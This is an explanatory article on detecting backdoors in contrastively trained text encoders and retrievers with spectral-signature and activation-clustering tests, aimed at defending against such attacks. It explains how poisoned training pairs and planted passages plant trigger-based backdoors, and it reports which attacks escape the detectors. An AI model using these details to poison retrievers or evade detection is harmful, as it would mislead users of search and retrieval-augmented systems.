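# Spectral signatures and activation clustering in contrastively trained text encoders

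## What is a contrastively trained text encoder, and what does a backdoor in one look like?

Spectral signatures and activation clustering are statistical tests for finding poisoned examples, which an attacker has tampered with to change how a neural network behaves. Both tests examine the network's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers designed them for classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of classes and whose representations of poisoned examples often form a separate group from those of clean ones. A text encoder has no classes and instead turns a text into a vector, called its embedding, so that related texts get nearby vectors. Search engines that match by meaning depend on such encoders, as do chatbots that look up documents before they answer.

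### From text to vector

Many text encoders are based on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers (12 in the base version). Each layer updates every token's vector with information from the other tokens. The last layer outputs one vector per token, but search needs one vector per text, so the encoder reduces them to one in a step called pooling. Some encoders keep only the vector of a special marker token at the start of the input, and others average all the token vectors, which is called mean pooling.

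Pooling alone gives poor embeddings. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) measured how well the similarity of BERT's vectors, without further training, agreed with human ratings of sentence pairs. On a scale where 100 is perfect rank agreement, the marker token's vector averaged 29.19 over seven datasets, and mean pooling averaged 54.81. Averaging GloVe vectors, an older technique with one fixed vector per word, scored higher, at 61.32. After fine-tuning on labelled sentence pairs, the base model reached 74.89. The layout of an embedding space therefore depends heavily on this last stage of training on pairs, which is also where poisoned pairs can enter.

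A retriever is a text encoder, or a pair of them, that ranks passages by their similarity to a query. The two-encoder design became standard with Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*. Their system has one BERT network for questions, $E_Q$, and another for passages, $E_P$. Each outputs the marker token's vector, which has 768 numbers. The score of passage $p$ for query $q$ is the dot product of the two vectors, the sum of the products of their matching coordinates:

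$$s(q,p) = E_Q(q)^{\top} E_P(p)$$

Since a passage's vector does not depend on the query, the system can compute it in advance. Karpukhin and colleagues encoded 21 million Wikipedia passages this way. When a question arrives, the system encodes only the question, and an index returns the passages with the highest scores. Reimers and Gurevych estimate that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes about 65 hours if BERT reads every pair jointly, and about 5 seconds with separate embeddings. The drawback is that the system uses a single score to measure relevance, so it returns any passage whose vector scores high against the query, whatever the reason.

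Many retrievers instead use cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors, so it compares only their directions. If an encoder normalises its vectors, scaling them all to length 1, the two measures are identical. Karpukhin and colleagues found that the plain dot product worked better than cosine in their system, but later encoders often normalise. *SciTBERT* (2026), a BERT-family model for scientific text, uses mean pooling and normalises its vectors.

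### The contrastive loss

Contrastive training pulls the embeddings of matching texts together and pushes those of non-matching texts apart. The usual loss is InfoNCE, which *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced. For a batch of $B$ matching pairs it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp(s(q_i,p_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{c\in C_i}\exp(s(q_i,c)/\tau)}$$

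Here $q_i$ is the $i$-th query and $p_i$ is its matching passage, called the positive. The candidate set $C_i$ contains $p_i$ and some wrong passages, called negatives. The function $s$ is the dot product or cosine similarity, and log is the natural logarithm. The fraction is the probability the model assigns to $p_i$ among the candidates. The temperature $\tau$ is a small positive number that controls how strongly differences in score affect this probability. The loss is small when the positive scores well above every negative.

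Most negatives don't have to be collected separately, because the positives for other queries in the batch can be used as negatives. These in-batch negatives are usually easy, since a passage about mountains rarely looks like the answer to a question about painting. A hard negative is a wrong passage that resembles a right one. Karpukhin and colleagues used BM25, a keyword ranking formula, to find passages that share many words with the question but lack the answer. Adding one per question raised the share of questions with an answer among the top five passages from 55.8% to 65.8% on the development set of Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries.

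A batch of two queries shows why. Let $q_1$ be "Who painted the Mona Lisa?" and $q_2$ be "How high is Everest?", with the answers in passages $p_1$ and $p_2$ respectively. A hard negative $h$ describes the theft of the Mona Lisa without naming the painter. Suppose $\tau = 0.1$ and the cosine similarities are as follows.

| | $p_1$ (painter) | $p_2$ (Everest) | $h$ (theft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q_1$ | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
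| $q_2$ | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

For $q_1$, dividing by the temperature gives 8, 1 and 7, and the exponentials are about 2,981, 2.7 and 1,097. The right passage's share of the total is 2,981 / 4,080, or 0.731, so the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.314. Without $h$, the share would be 0.999 and the loss 0.0009, so the model would learn almost nothing from this query. For $q_2$, the loss is 0.0012 even with $h$ included. The batch loss is the average, 0.158, and nearly all of it comes from the hard negative $h$. Training pushes each wrong passage away from the query in proportion to its share of the total, so it pushes $h$ away from $q_1$ about 400 times as strongly as it pushes $p_2$ away.

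Lower temperatures sharpen this further. At $\tau = 0.1$, a cosine gap of 0.1 makes one candidate's exponential 2.7 times another's. At 0.01, the value in *SciTBERT*, the same gap makes it about 22,000 times as large. The loss is also used to train retrievers built on large language models. In *Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Can Be Strong and Efficient Retrievers* (2026), each query comes with 15 hard negatives, so a batch of 32 queries gives every query 512 candidates.

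### How poisoned pairs plant a backdoor

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a word, phrase or pattern. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, a backdoored classifier learns to associate the trigger with a target class. A retriever has no target class, but an attacker can tie the trigger to a place in the embedding space. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes this as manipulating "representation geometry rather than only output decision boundaries".

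The contrastive loss does the work. Suppose some training pairs carry the trigger in both the query and the passage, while their topics vary. The loss pulls each of these pairs together. The trigger is the one thing they all share, so the encoder can lower the loss by letting the trigger shift both vectors in a common direction. In a simplified picture, the trigger adds $a\mathbf{t}$ to the query vector $\mathbf{q}$ and $b\mathbf{t}$ to the passage vector $\mathbf{p}$, where $\mathbf{t}$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to the ordinary content of both. The score becomes

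$$(\mathbf{q}+a\mathbf{t})^{\top}(\mathbf{p}+b\mathbf{t}) = \mathbf{q}^{\top}\mathbf{p} + ab$$

The bonus $ab$ does not depend on the topic. A query without the trigger has $a = 0$ and gets the ordinary ranking. A query with the trigger moves towards every passage that carries it, including unrelated passages that the attacker has added to the collection.

Long, Deng and colleagues (2024; final version 2025) built such a backdoor in *Whispers in Grammars*, using ordinary grammar mistakes as the trigger. They introduced mistakes into 20% of the training pairs but kept each poisoned query paired with its correct answer. They then put mistakes into 10,000 of the 21 million passages in the Wikipedia collection, which gives the paper's often-quoted poisoning rate of 0.048%. That rate describes only the searchable collection, and the poisoned share of the training data was about 400 times higher.

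On Natural Questions, the backdoored retriever returned at least one of the attacker's passages in the top five for 0.53% of error-free queries, the same rate as a clean retriever, and for 18.92% of queries with mistakes. Across the study's five question sets, the rate for queries with mistakes ranged from 8.79% to 52.22%. Part of this increase could arise because even clean encoders place text with errors near other text with errors. In a control with a different retriever, Contriever, queries with mistakes retrieved the attacker's passages in 1.56% of cases before poisoning and 8.86% after, which suggests that this effect is small. NIST notes that backdoor attacks normally require control of both training data and test inputs, but here the attacker doesn't need to control the inputs, because users supply the trigger themselves when they write carelessly.

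Hard negatives made the retriever more vulnerable. Long and colleagues varied the negatives on WebQuestions, another question set, and measured how often an attacker's passage reached the top five results.

| Negatives per query | Error-free queries | Queries with mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 127 in-batch | 0.10% | 3.45% |
| 127 in-batch, poisoned ones removed | 1.03% | 8.42% |
| 63 in-batch, 64 hard | 0.25% | 10.33% |
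| 63 in-batch, 64 hard, poisoned ones removed | 7.19% | 50.10% |
| 128 hard | 14.47% | 59.94% |

Long and colleagues attribute the pattern to what the negatives contain. In-batch negatives include passages from other poisoned pairs, so the loss weakens the backdoor by pushing a poisoned query away from passages that share its trigger. Hard negatives come mostly from clean text and don't have this effect. Consistent with this explanation, removing poisoned passages from a mixed set of negatives raised the attack's success from 10.33% to 50.10%. But the same removal without hard negatives raised it only from 3.45% to 8.42%, so the absence of this push cannot fully explain the pattern. Hard negatives probably also help the attack directly, because they match the query's topic but contain no mistakes, so the encoder can easily use the mistakes to identify the right passage. They also make the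 attack easier to notice, since with hard negatives alone even error-free queries retrieved planted text in 14.47% of cases.

### What a defender can look for

A backdoored retriever leaves traces in its training data, in the queries it receives and in the collection it searches. Each of these may be held by different people.

Whoever trains or fine-tunes the encoder can inspect the training data for poisoned pairs, but an organisation that downloads a finished encoder usually cannot. NIST therefore distinguishes cleaning a training set from inspecting a finished model.

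Triggered queries appear only once the retriever is in use. The search service's operator receives them unlabeled among ordinary traffic, while the people who trained the encoder may never see one. The operator can also counter the attack without identifying triggered queries, by paraphrasing every query. When Long and colleagues used ChatGPT to paraphrase queries that contained mistakes, the attack's top-five success fell from 6.59% to 0.10% in a smaller collection of 210,000 passages. They caution that paraphrasing can change a query's meaning.

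Planted passages are documents that an attacker adds to the searchable collection. Whoever maintains the collection can read every document in it and, with access to the encoder, embed them. For defenders without that access, *ProGRank* (2026) uses a surrogate encoder. It is harder to know who wrote a passage. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes collections that include wikis, crawled pages and user submissions, and notes that a retrieval library such as FAISS does not track who owns a document.

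Planted passages do not prove that anyone tampered with the encoder. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes backdoors implanted in training from attacks that leave the encoder untouched, in which the attacker only writes documents that are retrieved when a query contains the trigger. A search for poisoned training pairs would find nothing in the second kind of attack.

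Research has concentrated on planted text. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 64 attack papers, of which 42 begin with content planted before retrieval and 5 with manipulation of the retrieval step, which includes backdoored encoders. Only 4 of 56 defence papers work mainly on the collection itself. Xu and colleagues also observe that defences later in the pipeline often assume that poisoned text is anomalous or separable, while newer attacks use fluent text that fits the collection. Long and colleagues' planted passages were about as probable under the language model GPT-2 as ordinary Wikipedia text, so a filter on improbable wording could not pick them out.

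### How to score a detector

A detection test gives each example a score and flags those above a threshold. Recall is the fraction of poisoned examples that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the fraction of clean examples that it flags. Suppose two poisoned examples score 0.9 and 0.4, and five clean ones score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.6, the test flags one of the two poisoned examples and one of the five clean ones, so recall is 50% and the false-positive rate is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 raises recall to 100% and the false-positive rate to 40%.

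AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability, given here as a percentage, that a random poisoned example scores above a random clean one. The two poisoned texts and five clean texts form ten poisoned–clean pairs. The poisoned text at 0.9 scores above all five clean texts and the one at 0.4 scores above three, so the poisoned text scores higher in eight of the ten pairs and the AUROC is 80. Chance level is 50, and a value well below 50 means that clean examples tend to score higher than poisoned ones.

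None of these measures depends on the poisoned share ε, the fraction of examined examples that are poisoned or triggered, but the defender's workload does. In Long and colleagues' training data, ε was 0.2, so a test with perfect recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag one clean pair for every 25 poisoned ones. In their collection, ε was 0.00048, so the same test would flag all 10,000 planted passages along with about 210,000 clean ones.

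## How do the two tests find poisoned examples in a classifier?

In a typical attack on an image classifier, the attacker takes images from one class, adds a trigger such as a single coloured pixel, and relabels them as a different "target" class. The training examples with the target label then include a large group of correctly labelled images and a small group of poisoned ones. Spectral signatures and activation clustering both look for the small group in the trained network's representations. The defender has the training data and the network but doesn't know the trigger or the target class, so they test every class separately.

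### The spectral signature algorithm

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, gave the following procedure.

1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Take all the training examples with one label, and record each one's representation $\mathbf{r}_i$ at a chosen layer.
3. Centre the representations by subtracting their mean $\bar{\mathbf{r}}$ from each.
4. Find the top singular vector $\mathbf{v}$, which is the vector of length 1 along which the centred representations vary most.
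5. Give each example the score $z_i = \left((\mathbf{r}_i-\bar{\mathbf{r}})^{\top}\mathbf{v}\right)^2$.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every label, then retrain the network from scratch on the remaining data.

The score is squared because the sign of $\mathbf{v}$ is arbitrary, so the poisoned examples may lie at either end of that direction. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a recent defence that still uses this analysis, explains why they should lie at an end. All poisoned examples share the trigger, which the network learns to link to the target label. Their representations therefore align more with one another than with those of clean examples in the class, which creates an outlying direction.

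*Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that the test ranks examples but doesn't determine whether a class contains any poison. Step 6 therefore removes examples from clean classes too. Suppose ten classes have 5,000 clean images each, and the attacker adds 250 poisoned images to one of them. If the defender guesses the number of poisoned images correctly, the test removes 375 images from every class, or 3,750 in total. Even if these include all 250 poisoned images, the other 3,500 are clean, so the false-positive rate is 7%.

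### Why a small group can determine the top direction

Suppose the clean and poisoned representations in a class have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much they vary in each direction, but different means. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the means and ε the poisoned share. The mean of the whole class then lies a fraction ε of the way from the clean mean to the poisoned one. The clean mean is $\varepsilon\|\Delta\|$ away from it, and the poisoned mean is $(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|$ away. Weighting the squares of these distances by the sizes of the groups gives the variance that the gap adds along $\Delta$:

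$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon^2\|\Delta\|^2+\varepsilon\,(1-\varepsilon)^2\|\Delta\|^2=\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$$

In directions perpendicular to $\Delta$ nothing changes. The covariance of the whole class is therefore

$$\Sigma_{\text{class}}=\Sigma+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}$$

If the added variance exceeds the largest variance that the clean data have in any direction, the top singular vector must point at least partly along $\Delta$. Less added variance can be enough if the clean data vary a good deal along $\Delta$, because the condition covers the worst case, in which they hardly vary in that direction.

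With 5,000 clean and 250 poisoned images, ε is 250 / 5,250, or 0.0476, and ε(1−ε) is 0.0454. If the largest clean variance is 1, $\|\Delta\|^2$ must exceed 1 / 0.0454 = 22.05, so $\|\Delta\|$ must exceed about 4.7. At that distance, the clean mean lies 0.22 from the class mean and the poisoned mean lies 4.48 from it. Squared, these distances are 0.05 and 20, which is why poisoned images get the high scores. The gap must be wider when poisoned images are rarer, so with only 50 of them, $\|\Delta\|$ would have to exceed 10.1.

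Tran and colleagues prove a stronger condition, which also ensures that a threshold can separate the groups. They call two groups ε-spectrally separable if, for some threshold on the distance from the class mean along $\mathbf{v}$, less than a fraction ε of the clean group lies above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned group lies below it. For ε below one half, they show that this holds whenever

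$$\|\Delta\|^2\geq\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The two groups don't need to have the same covariance. In the example, 6 / 0.0476 is 126, so $\|\Delta\|$ must be at least 11.2σ.

The constant 6 is just large enough here. At a gap of 11.2σ, the proof puts $\mathbf{v}$ within about 25 degrees of $\Delta$, so the two means are still at least 10.2σ apart along $\mathbf{v}$. At that separation, the clean mean lies about 0.5σ from the class mean, and the poisoned mean about 9.7σ from it. Suppose the threshold is 5.1σ from the class mean. A clean example above the threshold or a poisoned example below it must lie at least 4.6σ from its own group's mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, which applies to distributions of any shape, at most 1/4.6², or about 4.7%, of a group can lie that far from its mean, which is just under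 the ε of 4.76%. Bell-shaped data would have almost no overlap, so the condition is stricter than most real data would require. The paper also proves a version for finite samples, with a constant of 10, which raises the required gap to 14.5σ. Tran and colleagues describe their choice of constants as somewhat arbitrary.

Their measurements on real images clearly show the added direction. The table lists the three largest singular values of the centred representations for two target classes, with and without poisoned images. Each singular value is the square root of the sum of the squared distances from the mean along one direction.

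| | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean birds | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
| Birds with poisoned planes | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |
| Clean cats | 1,017 | 892 | 878 |
| Cats with poisoned cars | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 |

The two largest values for the clean birds, 1,194 and 1,116, become the second and third largest, almost unchanged, when the planes are added. The same happens with the cats. In both classes, the poison adds a new direction with the largest value and moves the old ones down one place.

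The same measurements give an estimate of the gap's size, ‖Δ‖. Adding the planes moved the mean of the bird class by 6.19, which should equal ε‖Δ‖. Tran and colleagues report that these two backdoors needed 10% poisoning, or 500 images, so ε is 1/11 and ‖Δ‖ is about 68. That is 4.0 times the clean birds' largest standard deviation. For the cats, the ratio is 5.6. At this ε, the simple variance condition requires a ratio of 3.5, and the paper's guarantee requires 8.1. Both backdoors therefore met the simple condition but not the guarantee's requirement, and the scores of clean and poisoned images still separated clearly in a class with 500 poisoned images.

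### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Their classifier was a ResNet, a common type of image network. The attacker added 250 or 500 poisoned images to the target class, each marked with a single pixel, an X shape or an L shape as the trigger. The main results cover eight attacks with 250 poisoned images and eight with 500. Attack success is the percentage of test images containing the trigger that the network assigned to the target class.

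| Poisoned images per run | Removed, all eight runs | Lowest recall in one run | Attack success before | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1,902 of 2,000 (95.1%) | 77.2% | 74.2–99.8% | 0–8.3% |
| 500 | 3,989 of 4,000 (99.7%) | 98.6% | 89.8–99.9% | 0–8.2% |

The figures above 8% come from a single attack with cats as the target class. Even a network trained on clean data classified 8.0% of that attack's triggered test images as cats. Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed between 92% and 93%, so losing some clean training images did little harm.

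Recall depended on how well the network had learned the backdoor. Among the runs with 250 poisoned images, the weakest backdoor succeeded on 74.2% of triggered images, and the test left 57 poisoned images in the data. It left 24 for the next weakest backdoor, which succeeded on 83.3%, and none for backdoors that succeeded on more than 97%. This favours the defender, since the poison that the test misses tends to work least well. Retraining on the data that still contained the 57 poisoned images brought the attack's success rate down to 2.0%.

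The spectral signature test needs representations that the network has learned. When Tran and colleagues applied it directly to the pixels, the signal was too weak to detect. Simpler statistics on the learned representations did not work either. Clean and poisoned vectors overlapped substantially in length, and projecting them onto a random direction did not separate them.

A class can also contain natural groups that have nothing to do with poison. To test this case, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", and added poisoned cars to it. The test removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. After the reply to the reviews, one NeurIPS referee for *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) was still concerned that nobody had tested the method on benign outliers or strongly multimodal data. The variance formula supports that concern, because ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² is the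 same whether the small group is poisoned or natural. Cats and dogs, with about 5,000 images each, are also an easier case than a rare subgroup far from everything else in its class.

The test worked less well in later experiments with other images. *PiDAn* (2022) applied it to ILSVRC2012, a photo collection with a thousand classes, and to German traffic signs, and removed the top-scoring 15% of examples. This caught less than 50% of the poisoned photos and less than 30% of the poisoned traffic signs. The backdoors still had high success rates after retraining.

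### The activation clustering algorithm

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) started from a similar idea in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. A network can give a clean stop sign and a poisoned speed-limit sign the same label for different reasons. It detects the features of a stop sign in the first, and those of a speed-limit sign plus a trigger in the second. This difference should be visible in the activations (the outputs of the network's units). The procedure has five steps.

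1. Train the network on the untrusted data, and record every training example's activations in the last hidden layer, just before the output.
2. Group the activations by class.
3. Reduce each example's activations to 10 numbers with independent component analysis, a method that looks for statistically independent directions.
4. Split each class into two clusters with k-means. This algorithm starts with two centres, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its examples, and repeats until the assignments settle.
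5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

Step 3 reduces the number of dimensions because distances become less informative as that number grows, with near and far points becoming almost equally distant. Chen and colleagues got roughly equal results with 6, 10 and 14 components. They found independent component analysis more effective than principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance. BackdoorBench, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, uses PCA in its version.

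The original experiments used two image datasets and one text dataset. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the trigger was a pattern of inverted pixels in one corner, and the attacker labelled each poisoned digit as the next one up. In LISA, a set of American traffic signs, the trigger was an image like a sticky note, which the attacker added to stop signs before labelling them as speed limit signs. In a set of film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, the trigger was the made-up word "travelerthehorse", which the attacker added to the end of positive reviews before labelling them negative.

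The table shows how well the two clusters matched the true division into clean and poisoned examples. F1 combines recall with precision, which is the fraction of suspected examples that are poisoned. F1 is 100% only if recall and precision are both 100%.

| Data | Poisoned share | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, activations | 10% | 99.97% | 99.96% |
| MNIST, raw pixels | 10% | 58.6% | 15.8% |
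| LISA, activations | 15% and 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, activations | 10% | 100% | 100% |

The text result is the closest of these to text encoders, but it comes from a single experiment with a trigger that is easy to spot. The model was a small convolutional network trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and every poisoned review ended in the same nonsense word, which no clean review contained. The clusters contained 4,798 and 479 reviews. When Chen and colleagues extracted the main topics of each cluster, the trigger word appeared in the smaller one along with "good" and "fun", which are odd words for negative reviews. A trigger made of ordinary grammar mistakes, like the one Long and colleagues used against retrievers, would leave no such obvious word.

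Chen and colleagues also merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class to see whether k-means would split it by digit instead of by poison. It still separated poisoned from clean images with 99.9% accuracy. They suggest that the network never had to learn the difference between a 7 and an 8, because both had the same label. It did have to learn the difference between the source and target classes, and poisoned images still look much like their source class. If so, the labels help the test by reducing natural differences within a class and increasing those between classes.

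### Deciding whether a cluster is poisoned

K-means with two clusters splits every class in two, even a class with no poison in it. Chen and colleagues proposed three rules for step 5. The size rule flags a cluster if it contains a smaller share of the class than the largest share the attacker could have poisoned. It relies on their finding that clean classes tend to split more evenly.

The silhouette rule measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each example, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the members of the other cluster. The example's silhouette is

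$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

An example with $a=2$ and $b=5$ has a silhouette of 0.6. The score for the class is the average silhouette of its examples, which is near 0 when the two clusters overlap. If the average is high, the defender suspects the smaller cluster. Chen and colleagues recommend a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

For the reclassification rule, the defender trains a new network without the suspected cluster and uses it to classify the examples in that cluster. The score is the number of examples that receive their given label, divided by the number that receive the most common other label. A score below 1 means that the new network gives more of the examples that other label than their given one, which is expected if the attacker changed the labels.

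Chen and colleagues compared the rules on ten classes, each in a poisoned and a clean version.

| Measure | Poisoned classes | Clean classes |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller cluster's share of the class | 9–29% | 30–47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09–0.33 | 0.07–0.11 |
| Reclassification score | 0–0.13 | 3.5–315.5 |

Reclassification was the only rule with a wide margin, and Chen and colleagues consider it the best. It also takes the most computation, because it requires training another network, and it depends on class labels. The size rule separated the two groups by one percentage point. The silhouette scores overlapped, so a threshold of 0.10 flags nine of the ten poisoned classes but also three clean ones, while 0.15 flags seven poisoned classes and no clean ones. Chen and colleagues say a trusted clean dataset would help to set the threshold, since poisoning a class usually raised its score.

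The overlap can be much worse for backdoors that arise in ordinary training without an attacker. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), sets of clean images and sets that also included backdoor examples had similar silhouette scores, and many of the highest scores belonged to clean sets.

In the imaging study *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) flags the smaller cluster only if it contains at most 35% of the class. Without this fixed limit, the test would report a suspicious cluster in every clean class. Even with it, the test would have flagged two of the ten clean classes in Chen and colleagues' comparison, which each had a cluster containing 30% of the class.

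Tamang trained five networks at each poisoning level. On clean chest X-rays, the guarded test raised no false alarms. On clean CIFAR-10, it raised none for three of the networks but flagged 3.5% and 3.0% of the training images for the other two. Only the random seed differed between the five networks, so these alarms came from chance differences in what the networks had learned.

With poison, the results depended on how much of the target class was poisoned. In the X-ray experiment with the most poison, 28% of the class was poisoned, and the test caught between 466 and 471 of the 471 poisoned images without flagging any clean ones. In CIFAR-10, the attacker changed 10% of the whole training set, which increased the target class from 5,000 to 10,000 images, half of them poisoned. Neither cluster then had to be a clear minority, and the guarded test flagged nothing, even though the backdoor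 worked on 97.2% of triggered images.

The spectral test also failed in that experiment, with an AUROC of 54.5. Tamang does not explain this failure, but it may follow from the derivation above. When ε is one half, the clean and poisoned means lie on opposite sides of the class mean, at equal distances from it. Squaring removes the sign, so both groups get similar scores. Tran and colleagues' guarantee does not cover this case because it requires ε below one half.

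Tamang's other AUROC figures for the spectral test understate its performance. The study converts scores to ranks within each class before comparing all the images, so the top images of every clean class rank as high as the poisoned ones. In the X-ray experiment with 28% poison, even perfect separation within the target class would give an AUROC of only about 90.0, and the measured value was 89.4. For CIFAR-10 with half the class poisoned, the test did fail, since its AUROC was 54.5 and the maximum possible was about 78.

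### Separation varies by layer and by attack

The results of both tests depend on which layer the defender examines. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, describes finding a suitable representation as crucial to the spectral test. Tran and colleagues found that the spectral test worked on many of the later layers of their network, and they reported results for the second-to-last block, where it removed poisoned examples best on average. Chen and colleagues found that using only the last hidden layer improved detection on MNIST and suggest that the low-level features in earlier layers mostly add noise.

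In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) found that no single layer separates poisoned from clean examples in every attack. They plotted the representations of clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 images at different depths of a ResNet. In one attack, the trigger was a small patch, and the attacker relabelled the poisoned images of each class as the next class. The clean and poisoned images were visibly separate in shallow and middle layers, but the separation faded in the deeper layers, which activation clustering uses. When the attacker instead warped the images slightly and relabelled them in the same way, most layers showed no clear separation.

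Hou and colleagues also measured how well activation clustering detected a range of attacks on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the training data poisoned.

| Trigger | Labels of poisoned images | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | One target class | 99.54% | 0.00% |
| Slight warping | One target class | 90.36% | 0.00% |
| Blended pattern | One target class | 0.00% | 6.08% |
| Label-consistent attack | Unchanged, all from the target class | 0.00% | 7.40% |
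| Patch | Next class | 0.04% | 10.02% |
| Patch | Random wrong class | 0.66% | 9.94% |
| None | Unchanged | – | 7.31% |

The three patch attacks differ only in how the attacker assigned the labels, yet recall fell from 99.54% to below 1%. The backdoors still worked, with success rates of 83.4% for the next-class version and 92.5% for the random one. A visible trigger is therefore not enough for detection, which also depends on what the labels lead the network to learn. The label-consistent attack removes the contrast that Chen and colleagues rely on, because its poisoned images actually belong to the target class and have no separate source class to resemble.

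Some attacks leave poisoned and clean examples mixed together in the representations that these tests examine. The subtlety of the trigger can also matter. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a single changed pixel in CIFAR-10, which doesn't separate poisoned images well from clean ones. But Tran and colleagues found a clear new direction in the representations when they poisoned images of planes and cars with single-pixel triggers, so the size of a trigger alone does not predict whether a test will find it.

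## What do the tests examine when there are no classes?

Both tests compare examples with the same class label. A retriever's training pairs have no such labels, and contrastive training spreads clean queries out instead of gathering them into a few groups.

Without classes, a defender using spectral signatures or activation clustering must choose another set of texts to compare. They can pool all the queries or all the passages, sort texts into topic clusters and treat each cluster as a class, or test query–passage pairs, for instance by subtracting one vector from the other. Pooling needs no change to the tests, but it compares texts that have little in common. Topic clusters and pairs remove some of that variety before the test is run.

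### Pooling all queries or all passages

Pooling queries assumes that the trigger makes a larger and more consistent difference than anything else that varies between queries. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, pooled queries and ran both tests on backdoored retrievers. They took 1,000 real questions each from TriviaQA and MuSiQue and counted a question as triggered if it contained the trigger word "author". The triggered share was 0.8% in TriviaQA and 3.0% in MuSiQue.

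Their spectral test centres all the query embeddings together and computes the usual score. Their version of activation clustering reduces the embeddings to at most 50 principal components, splits them into two clusters with k-means and treats the smaller cluster as suspect. It then scores each query by how much closer it is to the smaller cluster's centre than to the larger one's.

Xu and colleagues fitted the tests on random samples of 128 questions and scored the other 872. When 0.8% of the questions are triggered, a sample contains one triggered question on average, and about a third contain none. In those samples, clean questions alone determine the top direction and the clusters.

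Pooling passages makes the same assumption about planted passages. Nobody appears to have published a trial of both tests on a backdoored retriever's pooled passages. Xu and colleagues had no planted passages to look for, because their attacker supplies only the encoder and leaves the collection unchanged. They also did not scan their poisoned training data, where the poisoned share was much higher, at 9.1%.

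Pooling has a precedent in models that process computer code. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) studied models that write short descriptions of code, a task without classes, in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*. They removed a fixed percentage of the highest-scoring examples, whatever their labels. They also scored examples on up to 50 singular vectors instead of one, since earlier work on code had found that ten or more gave better results. Using several vectors suits pooled data, where the direction that separates poisoned examples from clean ones may not be the one with the most variance.

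### What makes pooled embeddings vary

Much of the variation comes from topic. *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023) reports that after contrastive training, topical words dominate a sentence's embedding, and words such as "the" and "of" move with them.

Question type has a smaller effect. *Reading a Legal Question Word by Word* (2026) studied Vietnamese legal questions and found that numbers, dates and the names of laws moved the embedding about four times as far as question words did. But question words at the end of a sentence moved it against the direction of the content words in 95–99% of headlines. A small shift can still add noticeable variance if many queries share it.

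Clusters in a mixed collection can reflect language or source more than topic. In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026), Kiepura, Ash and colleagues tried to remove language and source information from embeddings without using labels for either. One of their methods ran k-means and used the clusters in place of the true labels. On two Swiss legal collections in German, French and Italian, this worked as well as using the true language labels, which suggests that the clusters corresponded to the languages. The clusters were a poorer substitute on US Supreme Court documents from three sources. In *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025), k-means clusters of congressional bill summaries and senators' tweets could consist mostly of one source.

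Kiepura and colleagues chose the number of clusters with the silhouette score, which Chen and colleagues had proposed as a sign of poison. In a multilingual collection, a high score may simply mean that the texts are in different languages.

Text length also affects embeddings, by an amount that depends on the encoder. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths. From 10 to 150 words, the average cosine similarity between two comments rose from 0.452 to 0.612 in BGE, a contrastively trained encoder, but stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 in mpnet, another such encoder. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) attributes most of this effect to mixed content. Joining different sentences brought embeddings closer together than repeating one sentence did, so the effect should be greater for long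 passages that cover several subjects than for short queries.

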